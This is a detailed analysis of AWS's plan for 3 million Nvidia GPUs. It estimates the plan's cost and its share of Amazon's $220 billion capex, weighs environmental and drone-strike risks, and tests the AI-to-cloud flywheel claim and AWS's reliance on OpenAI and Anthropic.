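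Amazon seems to be reducing its direct water use. Withdrawals at the sites it owns and runs fell by 2% in 2025, even though it had more sites, and Axios reports a 42% fall in Northern Virginia, one of AWS's largest regions. A single year's figures partly reflect the weather, so confirming the Virginia result will take a few more years of data.

### Emissions and local consent

The emissions from running the GPUs depend mostly on where the electricity comes from. In the central estimate, the full plan would use 58 TWh a year. At 0.37 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American average, generating it would release about 21 million tonnes a year. Nuclear, wind or solar power would bring the figure close to zero.

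Amazon replies that it has contracts for nuclear and renewable power, including 11 projects that combine solar panels with batteries, according to Power Magazine. But its emissions are rising, S&P Global reported in September. Clean power contracts reduce emissions most when they pay for new plants and supply electricity during the hours the GPUs use it.

Jassy has a better answer on diesel generators, which data centres keep for power cuts. He said operators have to register the generators' emissions as if they ran all the time, but AWS runs its own for about 10 hours a year. That makes them a small source of pollution in a normal year. His answer doesn't cover sites that use gas turbines as their regular supply.

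Local opposition could delay the plan. Garman counted more than 100 proposed moratoriums on data centres across the United States in October. He blames some of the opposition on misinformation, citing reports that foreign governments are spreading it deliberately, but concedes that the industry could do better. He also announced Built Together, an investment programme for the communities around Amazon's data centres.

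Money may persuade some towns to accept a data centre, but residents can oppose one even when they have accurate information. A one-year moratorium on a site due to open in early 2028 would delay the opening to early 2029, after the plan's deadline. AWS could put the GPUs elsewhere only if it had another building with spare power.

### The data centres Iran hit

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near an AWS data centre in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* called the strikes the first disruption of their kind.

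More strikes followed. An internal AWS memo described several zones as "hard down", meaning completely unavailable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian missile blitz takes down AWS data centers in Bahrain and Dubai*. On 30 April, AWS told customers that repairs would take several more months. Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers* put the total disruption at nearly half a year. A CRN report that Haranas linked to in September described AWS as unable to restore the damaged data centres.

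AWS divides each cloud region into several zones with separate buildings and power, so that customers' services can keep running when one zone fails. This works well if the zones fail independently. If each of three zones had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least two failing would be about 0.03%. But a war can cause all of them to fail together. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the standard backup arrangements failed in the Gulf because the strikes damaged several sites at once.

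AWS plans to spread the new GPUs across its regions worldwide, so the Gulf sites probably matter little to the total. The size of the newest campuses is a bigger concern. If AWS used all the power from the Comanche Peak plant for Rubin GPUs, that one site would hold about 330,000 of them, or 11% of the planned 3 million. A fire, a storm or a long fault at the plant could stop them all, and AWS would be unlikely to have that many spare GPUs elsewhere while its capacity is sold out.

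## Estimating the cost and its place in Amazon's $220 billion

The 3 million GPUs will probably cost AWS $240–290 billion, or $340–450 billion with the buildings and other equipment they need. These are estimates, because neither AWS nor Nvidia has published a price. The $220 billion in many headlines is the amount that Amazon as a whole expects to spend on long-lived assets in 2026 alone, not the cost of the GPUs.

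### What the $220 billion covers

Amazon's first forecast for the year, in February 2026, also covered the whole company. Amazon has since said that most of the money is for AWS, as 鲍 reported in October. The rest goes to projects such as warehouse robots and Leo, Amazon's satellite internet business. On the July call, Amazon said it had close to 400 satellites in orbit and expected to more than double its fleet of robotic arms in 2026, according to Statementdog's transcript.

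"Most" could mean 55% or 95%. Amazon's accounts narrow the range a little. AWS's property and equipment grew from $190 billion to $223 billion in the first quarter, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. Over the same three months, the whole company acquired about $56 billion of property and equipment, counting purchases, items it hadn't yet paid for and finance leases. (That total comes from subtracting the second quarter from the first half in Amazon's July release.)

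The $33 billion increase at AWS is 59% of the $56 billion. But that increase is after subtracting depreciation, the charge for ageing equipment, so AWS must have bought more than $33 billion worth. Assuming its depreciation for the quarter was $6–10 billion, AWS accounted for 70–77% of the $56 billion. The same share of $220 billion would be roughly $155–170 billion, which would still include ordinary servers and Trainium.

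CRN nevertheless put "AWS' $220B AI Plan" in the headline of Haranas's interview with Wood. A month later, also in CRN, Millward attributed the whole sum to AWS. Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger* (2026) correctly attributes the spending to Amazon but describes all of it as AI infrastructure.

The $220 billion and the 3 million GPUs cover different things and different years, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a valid cost per GPU. The result, about $73,000, happens to be close to a realistic price, which makes the mistake easy to miss.

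### From $128 billion to $220 billion

Amazon has raised its forecast for 2026 once.

| Date | Cash capex |
|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $128.3 billion |
| February 2026 | About $200 billion expected for 2026 |
| July 2026 | About $220 billion expected for 2026 |
| October 2026 | Still about $220 billion, with "meaningfully more" in 2027 |

At $220 billion, spending in 2026 would be 71% higher than in 2025. Purchases in the year to September were $94.8 billion higher than in the year before, an increase Amazon attributed mainly to AI in its third-quarter release.

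The quarterly figures are less steady than the forecast. Amazon spent $43.2 billion in the first quarter, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). It then spent $53.1 billion in the second and $75.9 billion in the third, a jump of 43% in three months, as 陆 (2026) reported in *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街*. The three quarters add up to $172.2 billion, which leaves this much for the fourth:

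$220 billion − $172.2 billion = $47.8 billion

To meet its forecast of "about" $220 billion for the year, Amazon would have to cut its spending by more than a third from the third quarter to the fourth. If it spent another $75.9 billion, as it did in the third quarter, the year's total would be about $248 billion. Amazon repeated the forecast on 29 October, when it already knew the third-quarter figure and was four weeks into the fourth quarter. Some of the third-quarter spending may therefore have been payment for equipment that arrived earlier, since Amazon's unpaid purchases had grown by $20.6 billion in the first half.

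(These figures are net. In the second quarter, for example, Amazon bought $54.2 billion of property and equipment and received $1.1 billion from sales and incentives. Someone who adds up the gross purchases will get a slightly higher total than Amazon's.)

Amazon hasn't published a capex figure for 2027. Four quarters of spending at the third quarter's level would total $304 billion, so $300 billion is a reasonable working assumption for "meaningfully more". Millward reported that Jassy said in October that Amazon had planned its capex for the next eight to ten quarters. That period ends between September 2028 and March 2029, so Amazon probably has an internal budget for nearly all of the GPU plan.

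### Why memory prices added $20 billion

Jassy blamed July's increase on the cost of memory, which AI servers use in large amounts. A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory beside the GPUs, and its 36 Vera CPUs can have up to 1.5 terabytes each. The total is up to about 75 terabytes, as much as in about 2,300 laptops with 32 gigabytes each. The rack also needs flash memory for its drives.

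Small changes in the price of memory therefore have a large effect on the total cost. If every rack had the full 54 terabytes of CPU memory, a rise of $1 per gigabyte would add $54,000 to the cost of each rack and $1.5 billion to the cost of 2 million Rubins. A rise of $10 per gigabyte would add $15 billion.

The same factories make high-bandwidth memory for GPUs and ordinary memory for other servers. High-bandwidth memory takes roughly three times as much silicon per gigabyte. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of both kinds. When they switch production lines to memory for GPUs, they make less for other servers, and a new factory takes years to build. AWS pays the higher prices on its ordinary servers too, so only part of the extra $20 billion relates to GPUs.

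Amazon raised its full-year forecast by 10% between February and July, which meant a 19% increase in planned spending for the second half. It had already spent $96.3 billion by the end of June, so the February forecast left $103.7 billion for the rest of the year and the July forecast left $123.7 billion. If we assume memory made up 30% of the planned second-half spending, its price would have had to rise by about 64% to account for the difference. If we assume it made up half, a rise of 39% would be enough.

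Half may be plausible. Morgan Stanley expects memory and storage to make up more than half of the $1.2 trillion it forecasts for cloud capital spending in 2027, according to a headline linked from 陆's article. That forecast still seems high, because the same budgets must also cover buildings and processors.

The $20 billion increase in July covers higher prices for machines Amazon had already planned, so it isn't evidence of a larger build-out. AWS customers may eventually pay some of the cost, since Amazon told analysts that month that new long-term contracts would reflect higher component prices.

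### First method: the price of a GPU

The relevant price covers a GPU and its share of the rack. The best starting point is SemiAnalysis's estimate that owning a Blackwell Ultra costs $2.31 an hour.

That hourly cost includes electricity and the building. At 1.88 kW per GPU, a PUE of 1.15 and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity comes to about $0.17 an hour. A building at $12 million per megawatt, with a yearly charge of 10%, adds about $0.26. The rest pays for the hardware:

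$2.31 − $0.17 − $0.26 = $1.88 an hour, or about $16,500 a year

At 10% interest, five yearly payments of $16,500 would repay a purchase of about $62,000, and four would repay about $52,000. SemiAnalysis may have used a different lifetime or interest rate, so a range of $50,000–65,000 is safer. The midpoint, rounded up to $60,000, implies $4.3 million for a rack of 72 GPUs.

Rubin's price is harder to estimate, but it will almost certainly be higher than Blackwell Ultra's because Rubin is faster and memory has become more expensive. Garman's figure of nearly twice the training performance suggests a ceiling of about twice the price, above which customers would get less training for their money than before. The table assumes $65,000–120,000 per Rubin, with $90,000 in the middle. The table also uses the most likely mix of chips and the 8.2 GW of IT power they need.

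| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million Blackwell Ultras | $50,000 each: $50 billion | $60,000 each: $60 billion | $65,000 each: $65 billion |
| 2 million Rubins | $65,000 each: $130 billion | $90,000 each: $180 billion | $120,000 each: $240 billion |
| GPUs in their racks | $180 billion | $240 billion | $305 billion |
| Buildings for 8.2 GW | $10 billion per GW: $82 billion | $12 billion per GW: $98 billion | $15 billion per GW: $123 billion |
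| Total | $262 billion | $338 billion | $428 billion |

The price of a Rubin matters most. Every $10,000 changes the total by $20 billion, as much as the whole July revision.

### Second method: the cost of a gigawatt

The other approach multiplies the electricity estimate by the cost per gigawatt of an AI data centre, including the chips. It doesn't need a price for Rubin, but estimates of the cost per gigawatt differ widely.

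The lowest estimate, about $33 billion per gigawatt, comes from Amazon's own spending. The company spent $128.3 billion in 2025 and added 3.9 GW of capacity. The estimate is rough. It is too high because the spending includes warehouses and buildings that hadn't opened yet, but too low for a site full of Nvidia GPUs because much of the new capacity went to ordinary servers and Trainium.

Huang gave a much higher figure on Nvidia's earnings call in August 2025: $50–60 billion for a gigawatt of AI data centre, with about $35 billion of that going to Nvidia. He was describing Nvidia's share of a growing market and had no reason to understate it, but his estimate predates the memory costs that raised Amazon's forecast in July 2026.

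| Cost per GW | Basis | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | Amazon's average for 2025 | 9.4 GW (whole sites) | $310 billion |
| $45 billion | The assumption used above for Louisiana | 8.2 GW (IT power) | $368 billion |
| $55 billion | Middle of Huang's range | 8.2 GW (IT power) | $450 billion |

The first row uses site power because Amazon's gigawatt figures probably cover whole sites. Huang didn't specify whether his figure does too. If it does, the last total would be about $518 billion.

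### Why the two methods disagree

Huang's figure gives a total $112 billion higher than the central case of the first method, and the difference has two parts.

About $46 billion of the difference comes from what AWS would pay Nvidia. At $35 billion per gigawatt, a Blackwell Ultra works out at $66,000, close to the estimate based on SemiAnalysis. But a Rubin uses 68% more power, so the same rate gives $110,000 instead of $90,000. Estimating the price by the gigawatt assumes that Nvidia earns the same amount per gigawatt in every generation. It may well earn more per gigawatt from Rubins, since they do more work with the same power.

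The other $66 billion is for everything Nvidia doesn't sell. Huang's range leaves about $20 billion per gigawatt for this, compared with $12 billion for buildings in the first method. The extra $8 billion per gigawatt could cover storage, other companies' networking equipment and on-site power plants, some of which the first method leaves out.

The total cost is probably between the two estimates, at $340–450 billion, of which Nvidia would receive $240–290 billion. If the August plan includes GPUs left over from March, and AWS therefore adds only 2.25 million, the first method's central estimate falls from $338 billion to $276 billion.

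### The share of each year's spending

Amazon won't spend this money evenly over time, because it pays for buildings well before it buys the servers. The next table spreads the central case of the first method over Amazon's timetable, assuming Amazon pays for the GPUs in the year they start running and for each building in equal parts over the two years before that.

| | Before 2026 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Total |
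|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs in their racks | – | $30 billion | $120 billion | $90 billion | $240 billion |
| Buildings | $36 billion | $43 billion | $19 billion | – | $98 billion |
| Total | $36 billion | $73 billion | $139 billion | $90 billion | $338 billion |

On these figures, the plan accounts for a third of Amazon's $220 billion in spending in 2026. The GPUs account for only 14%, because AWS is mostly paying for the buildings that later GPUs will need. If Amazon spent $300 billion a year in 2027 and 2028, the plan would take 46% of that in 2027 and 30% in 2028.

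The plan's share of 2026 capex could be higher. Nvidia's timetable has the first of the 2 million GPUs shipping in the second half of 2026. If deliveries were spread evenly, that year's GPU bill would rise from $30 billion to about $68 billion, and the plan's share of capex would rise to about half. The slow start of Rubin production makes this unlikely.

The 2027 column also helps check the larger estimates. If the whole plan cost $450 billion and the yearly pattern stayed the same, 2027 would cost about $185 billion. If AWS received three-quarters of $300 billion that year, it would have perhaps $225 billion to spend. The remaining $40 billion would have to pay for Trainium, ordinary servers and the sites for other machines opening in 2028 and 2029. That looks far too little, given the commitments to Anthropic and OpenAI. Either the GPUs will cost less than Huang's figure implies, or Amazon's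 "meaningfully more" is well above $300 billion.

### Discounts, networking and leases

A buyer of 3 million GPUs would normally expect a discount. Each 10% off the hardware would save AWS $24 billion in the central case. Trainium gives AWS some bargaining power, but Nvidia has little reason to cut prices while GPUs are scarce. SemiAnalysis's estimate may also already reflect what large buyers pay, in which case subtracting a discount would count it twice.

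Networking and the Groq chips in the March deal would raise the estimate. AWS plans to combine the Groq chips with six other kinds of Nvidia chip for inference, according to The American Bazaar (2026), which relayed Reuters' interview with Buck. Nobody has published the quantities. If storage and the links between racks add another 15% to the hardware price, the total would rise by $36 billion, unless SemiAnalysis's hourly cost already includes them.

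Leasing lowers capex but doesn't make the plan cheaper. Jassy said in October that most of AWS's capacity is "either owned or long-leased". If developers such as Stack own half of the new buildings and AWS rents them under operating leases, about $49 billion of the $98 billion moves from cash capex to rent paid over many years. A comparison with Amazon's capex should therefore exclude those buildings, but an estimate of the plan's full cost should include them.

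### Compared with Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres, as Herrera (2026) reported in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*. Another Fortune article from October, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*, gives a figure for each company.

| Company | Expected capex in 2026 |
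|---|---|
| Amazon | About $220 billion |
| Alphabet | Up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $170 billion |
| Meta | Up to $145 billion |

Amazon's lead over Alphabet was wider in the third quarter, when it spent $75.9 billion and Alphabet a little over $51 billion, according to D'Innocenzio.

But Amazon is the only one of the four with a large network of warehouses. If about $165 billion of its total is for AWS, as estimated above, its spending on cloud and AI is well below Alphabet's total and about level with Microsoft's. That comparison is approximate, because Microsoft usually includes finance leases in its capex and Amazon's cash figure leaves them out.

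## Testing the claim that AI sales feed other cloud sales

Amazon defends its spending partly by describing what it calls a flywheel, in which AI sales increase AWS's other sales, and those in turn increase AI sales. AWS's figures give some support to the first effect, because customers who use AI seem to need more ordinary computing. There is little evidence yet for the second. Much of AWS's recent growth could also have come from two very large customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, even if there is no flywheel.

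### Three versions of the flywheel

Matt Wood gave Haranas the fullest account of how AI sales could lead to other cloud sales. He said AI use leads to more agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task over many steps. Agents need CPUs and AWS's core services (the computing, storage, databases and networking it sold before the AI boom). Those services produce more data and applications, which lead to more AI use.

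In Jassy's version, from the October 2026 earnings call as 鲍 reported it, customers first move their existing software to AWS for its features and security. They then run AI close to their data, which uses more core services, and AWS reinvests in its features. TIME's *Inside Amazon’s Race to Build the AI Industry’s Biggest Datacenters* described a third version in 2025, in which Amazon invests in Anthropic, learns from it how to build better chips and data centres, and wins other customers with the results.

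The three versions of the claim need different evidence. If a company moves its payroll system to AWS, that supports Jassy's account, but it doesn't show whether agents produce useful data.

A loop can also be real and too weak to matter. Suppose every $100 of AI sales brings in $30 of core sales, and every $100 of core sales brings in $20 of AI sales. An extra $100 of AI sales leads to $30 of core sales, then $6 of AI sales, then $1.80 of core sales, and so on, for a total of about $138. The first $130 requires only that AI customers also buy core services. The loop adds the last $8. If both rates were 50%, the total would be $200 and the loop would account for $50 of it. (These rates are invented. AWS hasn't published the real ones.)

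### The evidence for each link

**From AI use to agents.** The best evidence would be the number of agents that customers keep running and what they spend on them. AWS has published figures on deployment instead. Tens of thousands of customers use AgentCore, its service for building and running agents, and in the third quarter of 2026 they deployed twice as many agents as in the previous three quarters combined, according to Millward. The base was small, since AgentCore was still in early adoption in October 2025 (MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025)). Deployments also don't measure continued use, because an agent may run all day or be abandoned after a test. Even so, this is the most plausible of the four links.

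When an agent fixes a bug in a program, an accelerator runs the model that decides each step. The agent also uses core services, such as a CPU to run the program, a database to supply records, and storage to keep the results. AWS could test whether agents raise core spending by comparing how customers' core spending changes after they start using agents with how it changes over the same period for similar customers who don't use them. It hasn't published such a comparison. Wood says only that customers who use more AI "also use more of our core AWS services". That would be true even if AI had no effect on core spending, because fast-growing companies buy more of everything.

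In July, Jassy attributed the rising use of CPUs to agents' tools, post-training and reinforcement learning (CRN). The last two mostly happen at companies that build models, so a good part of this link may be AI labs renting CPUs. Amazon also points to Graviton5, its newest CPU, which is growing nearly twice as fast as Graviton4 did. But a customer who switches from an Intel chip to Graviton raises Graviton's sales without necessarily spending more on core services.

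Testing the link from core services to data would require knowing how much data agents create, separately from data that customers bring in from their own buildings. The nearest published figure is for Lambda, a service that runs small pieces of code on demand. Millward reported that Lambda's run rate had passed $1 billion, about 0.5% of AWS's total. Jassy says 85% of the world's IT spending is still on customers' own premises, and he expects the balance to flip over 10 to 20 years. If he's right, data in AWS will grow for years with or without agents.

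Jassy argued in July 2025 that customers will want to run AI "close to where their other applications are running, where their data is" (Fortune, 2025). To support this, AWS would have to show that customers with a lot of data in its cloud buy more AI from it than customers who keep their data elsewhere. AWS has instead published growth figures for Bedrock. According to Amazon, Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on it. CRN reported that customers spent more on Bedrock in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined.

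That is very fast growth, but data is only one possible cause. AWS has also added OpenAI's latest models to Bedrock, and some customers probably came for those. Token use also grew faster than sales. If the Fortune 500's token use grew as fast as everyone else's, the price they paid per token fell by about 60%.

Two other facts count against this link. AWS now sells a service called AWS Context, which lets agents use a company's information "without requiring large-scale data migration", as Wood put it in an interview that Haranas (2026) published as *AWS AI Chief On Making AI ‘Cheap And Easy’*. If agents can work with data wherever it is, having data in AWS is a weaker reason to buy AI there. And Google Cloud's sales grew by 103%, according to a headline linked from Millward's article. Jassy says AWS holds far more applications and data than anyone else. If data were the main attraction,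 a smaller rival shouldn't be growing more than twice as fast. (It is easier to grow quickly from a smaller base, and Google also sells computing to Anthropic.)

### Separating AI from everything else

AWS's sales growth has risen for several quarters in a row. It was 20.2% in the third quarter of 2025 (Amazon) and 24% in the fourth (Amazon). In 2026, it was 28% in the first quarter (Amazon, 2026), 37% in the second and 39.3% in the third.

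AWS's sales rose by $4.6 billion from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by $3.8 billion from the second to the third. The quarterly increase shrank even as the annual growth rate went up, though one quarter is not enough to show a trend.

If AI sales feed other cloud sales, AWS's core sales should grow faster. Amazon doesn't report AI and core sales separately, so outsiders have to estimate them. The main evidence is Jassy's statement in July 2026 that the AI business had passed a run rate of $25 billion and was growing at a triple-digit percentage rate. AWS's total run rate was then $169 billion, up from about $123 billion a year earlier. If AI was at exactly $25 billion, the core run rate was $144 billion.

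"Triple-digit" growth can mean anything from a doubling to almost an elevenfold increase, and the estimate for core services depends on which it was.

| If AI sales grew | AI run rate a year earlier | Everything else a year earlier | Growth in everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $12.5 billion | $111 billion | 30% |
| Fourfold | $6.3 billion | $117 billion | 23% |
| Tenfold | $2.5 billion | $121 billion | 19% |

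In the first two cases, core services grew faster than AWS's overall rate of 20.2% in the third quarter of 2025, as expected if the flywheel works. In the third, they grew at about that rate. A doubling or fourfold increase seems more likely for a business that was already selling billions of dollars of AI, so core growth has probably picked up.

The estimate depends on how Amazon defines its AI business, which it hasn't explained. If an agent's CPU time counts as core, some of the 19–30% comes from AI demand, which would fit Wood's second link. If some GPU rentals don't count as AI, we could learn very little from the estimate.

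Jassy also compares the $25 billion with AWS's own run rate three years after it started, which was about $60 million (叶). The AI figure is more than 400 times as large, but AWS had to find its first customers, while the AI business could sell to companies that already had an AWS account.

### The "direct line of sight"

Wood told Haranas that AWS has "a direct line of sight into the demands across AI and our core business". AWS does have good information about demand, since it can see what customers use and reserve, and how long they commit for. Its backlog is the part of this information that outsiders can also see.

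| End of | AWS backlog |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | $200 billion |
| March 2026 | $364 billion |
| June 2026 | $496 billion |
| September 2026 | $578 billion |

The jump of $132 billion in the second quarter of 2026 came mostly from one contract. According to Belcourt's summary of the first-quarter earnings call, the March figure left out a deal with Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, which the companies signed in April. Anthropic has since put its minimum at $110 billion. Assuming AWS added that whole amount to its backlog, everything else contributed about $22 billion:

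$132 billion − $110 billion = $22 billion

That $22 billion is a net figure, because revenue leaves the backlog as AWS delivers the service. In the third quarter, the backlog rose by another $82 billion. Amazon listed new agreements with OpenAI, Meta and many others, but did not give their values. Nvidia, which supplies AWS's GPUs, is also on the list as a customer.

Sold-out capacity is the other sign of demand. Jassy said in October that AWS had sold all its capacity for 2026 and most of it for 2027, apart from a share it keeps for customers without reservations. This is good evidence that AWS can rent out what it installs at current prices. It also makes the flywheel harder to detect, because AWS's sales can then grow only as fast as it adds machines, whether the demand comes from the flywheel or from a few AI labs.

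A shortage might slow the loop between AI sales and other cloud sales. If labs reserve most of the new GPUs years ahead, fewer will be left for the ordinary companies that are supposed to build agents and generate data.

Also, not all of this demand is for Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic described its commitment as covering Trainium and Graviton, so the largest known contract in the backlog is mainly for Amazon's own chips. Anyone using the $578 billion backlog to justify 3 million GPUs should first subtract that contract.

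### How much comes from OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed in its IPO filing that it must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, and must pay the difference if it uses less. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculated that this minimum equals about 19% of AWS's backlog.

The best available figure for OpenAI comes from AIStockWire's tracker of AI contracts, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), which puts Amazon's contracts with the two labs at $248 billion in total. If that total includes Anthropic's contracts at the $110 billion minimum, OpenAI's come to $138 billion.

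| | Contracts with Amazon | Compared with the $578 billion backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $110 billion | 19% |
| OpenAI (by subtraction) | $138 billion | 24% |
| Both | $248 billion | 43% |

The 43% is probably too high, because AIStockWire counts contracts at face value, including maximum amounts that a customer may never spend, and AWS has already delivered some of the service. A range of 20–40% for the two labs is reasonable.

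Other customers would then account for at least $330 billion. The entire backlog a year earlier was $200 billion, so demand from customers other than these two companies has grown considerably. Some of that growth may come from a few other very large customers, such as Meta.

Smaller cloud companies disclose more about their dependence on large customers than Amazon does. In the September 2026 quarter, CoreWeave's largest customer provided 30% of its revenue and Nebius's provided 33% (Sean, 2026, *Customer Concentration, Explained*). American accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides 10% or more of its total revenue. Amazon's total includes its retail sales, so on third-quarter figures one customer could provide about $20 billion, or 44% of AWS's sales, before Amazon had to disclose it.

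### Whether the money goes round in a circle

Amazon has invested in both labs, which has led critics to ask whether it is paying for its own sales. The Anthropic case is better documented. By the end of June 2026, Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic and could be called on to invest another $15 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Amazon announced its latest investment together with Anthropic's promise to spend more than $100 billion on AWS. TIME noted in 2025 that much of Amazon's money would return to AWS as rent "in a weirdly circular way".

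If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it at AWS, AWS reports $5 billion of sales. Amazon owns more of Anthropic, but no outside customer has paid for anything. Those sales are legal and AWS does provide the computing, but they aren't evidence that anyone else wants it.

Even if Anthropic drew all $33 billion and spent every dollar at AWS, the money would cover only 30% of the $110 billion minimum. The other 70% has to come from customers or other investors.

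The main reply to the objection is that Anthropic's customers paid enough to cover its computing, although the company has other costs too. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, nearly as much as Amazon had invested in three years. Its bill for computing and infrastructure from all suppliers was $9.9 billion. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay according to use, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

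This is a good reply, but Anthropic's customers are much less committed than Anthropic is. Kahn reported that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June, they had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future service, a tenth of what Anthropic owes Amazon alone. Anthropic owes all its suppliers $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026, slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue. It can draw on $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, so it is unlikely to miss a payment soon. But if its growth stopped, it would be paying AWS partly with investors' money.

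Computing's share of its revenue has also been rising. Sean's growth rates imply that the share was about 48% in the second quarter and 58% in the third.

On a smaller scale, money also circulates between AWS and Anthropic through Bedrock. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces provided 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes. In an invented example, a company pays $100 to use Anthropic's Claude model on Bedrock, AWS keeps $20 and passes on $80, and Anthropic spends $40 of that on AWS servers. If AWS counts the full $100 as revenue, it reports $140 from $100 of outside money. If it counts only its share, it reports $60. Amazon may account for these sales differently between products. The customer is real either way, but adding Bedrock's sales to Anthropic's rent can count some of the same money twice.

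Less is known about OpenAI. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites an October report in the Financial Times that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion. A figure of about $70 billion had circulated a few weeks earlier, after investors adjusted OpenAI's revenue upwards to match Anthropic's method, which includes sales through cloud partners. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts for OpenAI, roughly 15 years of revenue at the lower rate, and found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of them. OpenAI has paying customers, but it needs many more to meet these commitments.

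PitchBook, a research firm, warns that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest investors as well as its largest commercial partners, so if either withdrew its support, both Anthropic's funding and its business would suffer. A setback at Anthropic would likewise reduce both AWS's sales and the value of Amazon's stake. Fortune (2026) put that stake at about $74 billion on paper, based on a February valuation that has since more than doubled. Gains on the stake appear in Amazon's net income but not in AWS's sales or operating income, so they don't inflate the growth rates above.

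Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler is less worried. He sees limited near-term contract risk for the large cloud providers, and more for companies that mainly rent out computing and depend on expensive borrowing (EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026)). That seems right for the next year or two, because AWS can rent out a machine that a lab gives up as long as other customers are waiting.

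### Growth without a loop

AWS's sales were $13.0 billion higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The table shows estimates of how much of that increase could have come from the two labs, if Anthropic spent between a third and a half of its $9.9 billion computing bill at AWS. The $1–2 billion for OpenAI is a guess because its payments to AWS aren't public. For simplicity, both labs' payments to AWS a year earlier are set to zero.

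| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.3 billion | $4.9 billion |
| OpenAI | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Both labs' share of the $13.0 billion increase | 33% | 53% |
| Growth in AWS's other sales | 26% | 18% |

Anthropic was already a large AWS customer in 2025, so the estimate exaggerates the labs' contribution and understates the growth in other sales.

On these figures, the two labs could account for most of the rise in AWS's growth rate from 20.2% to 39.3%. Sales to everyone else would have grown by 18–26%, not far from the earlier rate. Even without the flywheel, the labs' renting many machines for their fast-growing products and other customers' continued move to the cloud could explain these results.

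The estimate doesn't rule out a flywheel either. Growth of 18–26% is impressive for such a large business, particularly one short of capacity, and some of it probably comes from companies that started with AI and then bought core services. That supports the first half of the loop. To support the second half, AWS would have to show that buying those core services later led the same customers to spend more on AI.

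### What resellers see

CRN's reporters asked several companies that resell AWS or help customers use it about the claim. These companies talk to ordinary businesses every day, so their views are useful, but they earn more when AWS sells more.

Justin Copie, chief executive of Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing for AI is. He expects Amazon's spending to pay off in "two, three, maybe four years". He also said high prices limit what his company can do with AI. So he confirms the shortage but describes customers holding back, which is the opposite of an accelerating loop between AI sales and other cloud sales.

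Duane Barnes, president of RapidScale, reported more demand for help with controlling cloud costs and moving away from older suppliers. He expects customers to end up with a mix of public cloud, private cloud and their own machines. Scott Morrell, whose company Centroid Systems has long worked with Oracle, said about 40% of its new work combines Oracle's cloud with AWS or another cloud. Neither named AI as the cause in the remarks CRN published. Their remarks fit Jassy's account of migration better than Wood's account of agents.

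### Inference at ten times the right price

Jassy conceded on the a16z podcast in October that inference is still "an order of magnitude too expensive", or about ten times what it should cost. He described demand as a barbell, with AI labs that use enormous amounts of computing at one end and companies that use AI to cut costs, for instance in customer service, at the other. The middle is the software that businesses already run, and most businesses haven't yet added AI to it.

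AI sales should feed other cloud sales most in the middle, because that software holds the data. Wood also told Haranas that there are only "6 or 12 really meaningful, economically valuable workloads for AI" today, though he expects millions eventually.

Jassy thinks almost all existing business applications will use inference heavily in five to seven years. The cost of inference would have to drop by 28–37% a year to fall tenfold in that time. Trainium can't achieve this alone, because even if each generation improved price-performance by 30–40%, reaching a tenth of today's cost would take seven to nine generations. Smaller models and more efficient software would have to provide the rest of the reduction.

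Cheaper inference would also reduce what AWS earns from each token. If prices fell by 90%, customers would have to use ten times as many tokens to keep AWS's inference revenue level. Bedrock's 17-fold growth would then raise that revenue by only 70%.

Jassy's five to seven years end between 2031 and 2033. AWS plans to have all 3 million GPUs running by the end of 2028, and it expects servers to last five or six years. Many of the GPUs will therefore spend most of their useful life serving AI labs and the uses that businesses can already afford.

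## Testing whether the spending can pay for itself

At a rent of $4 an hour, a Blackwell Ultra would earn back its own price in a little over two years, and its price plus its share of the building's cost in about three years. These are estimates, and the rent is the least certain input. Amazon's free cash flow can't show whether the spending will pay for itself, because it would be negative at this stage even if every GPU turned out to be profitable.

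### Why free cash flow falls while profit rises

AWS spends cash 6 to 24 months before it can earn anything from that spending, according to Jassy's shareholder letter, quoted in *Andy Jassy Talks AWS AI Revenues* (2026). The faster AWS grows, the more of these early payments it makes at once.

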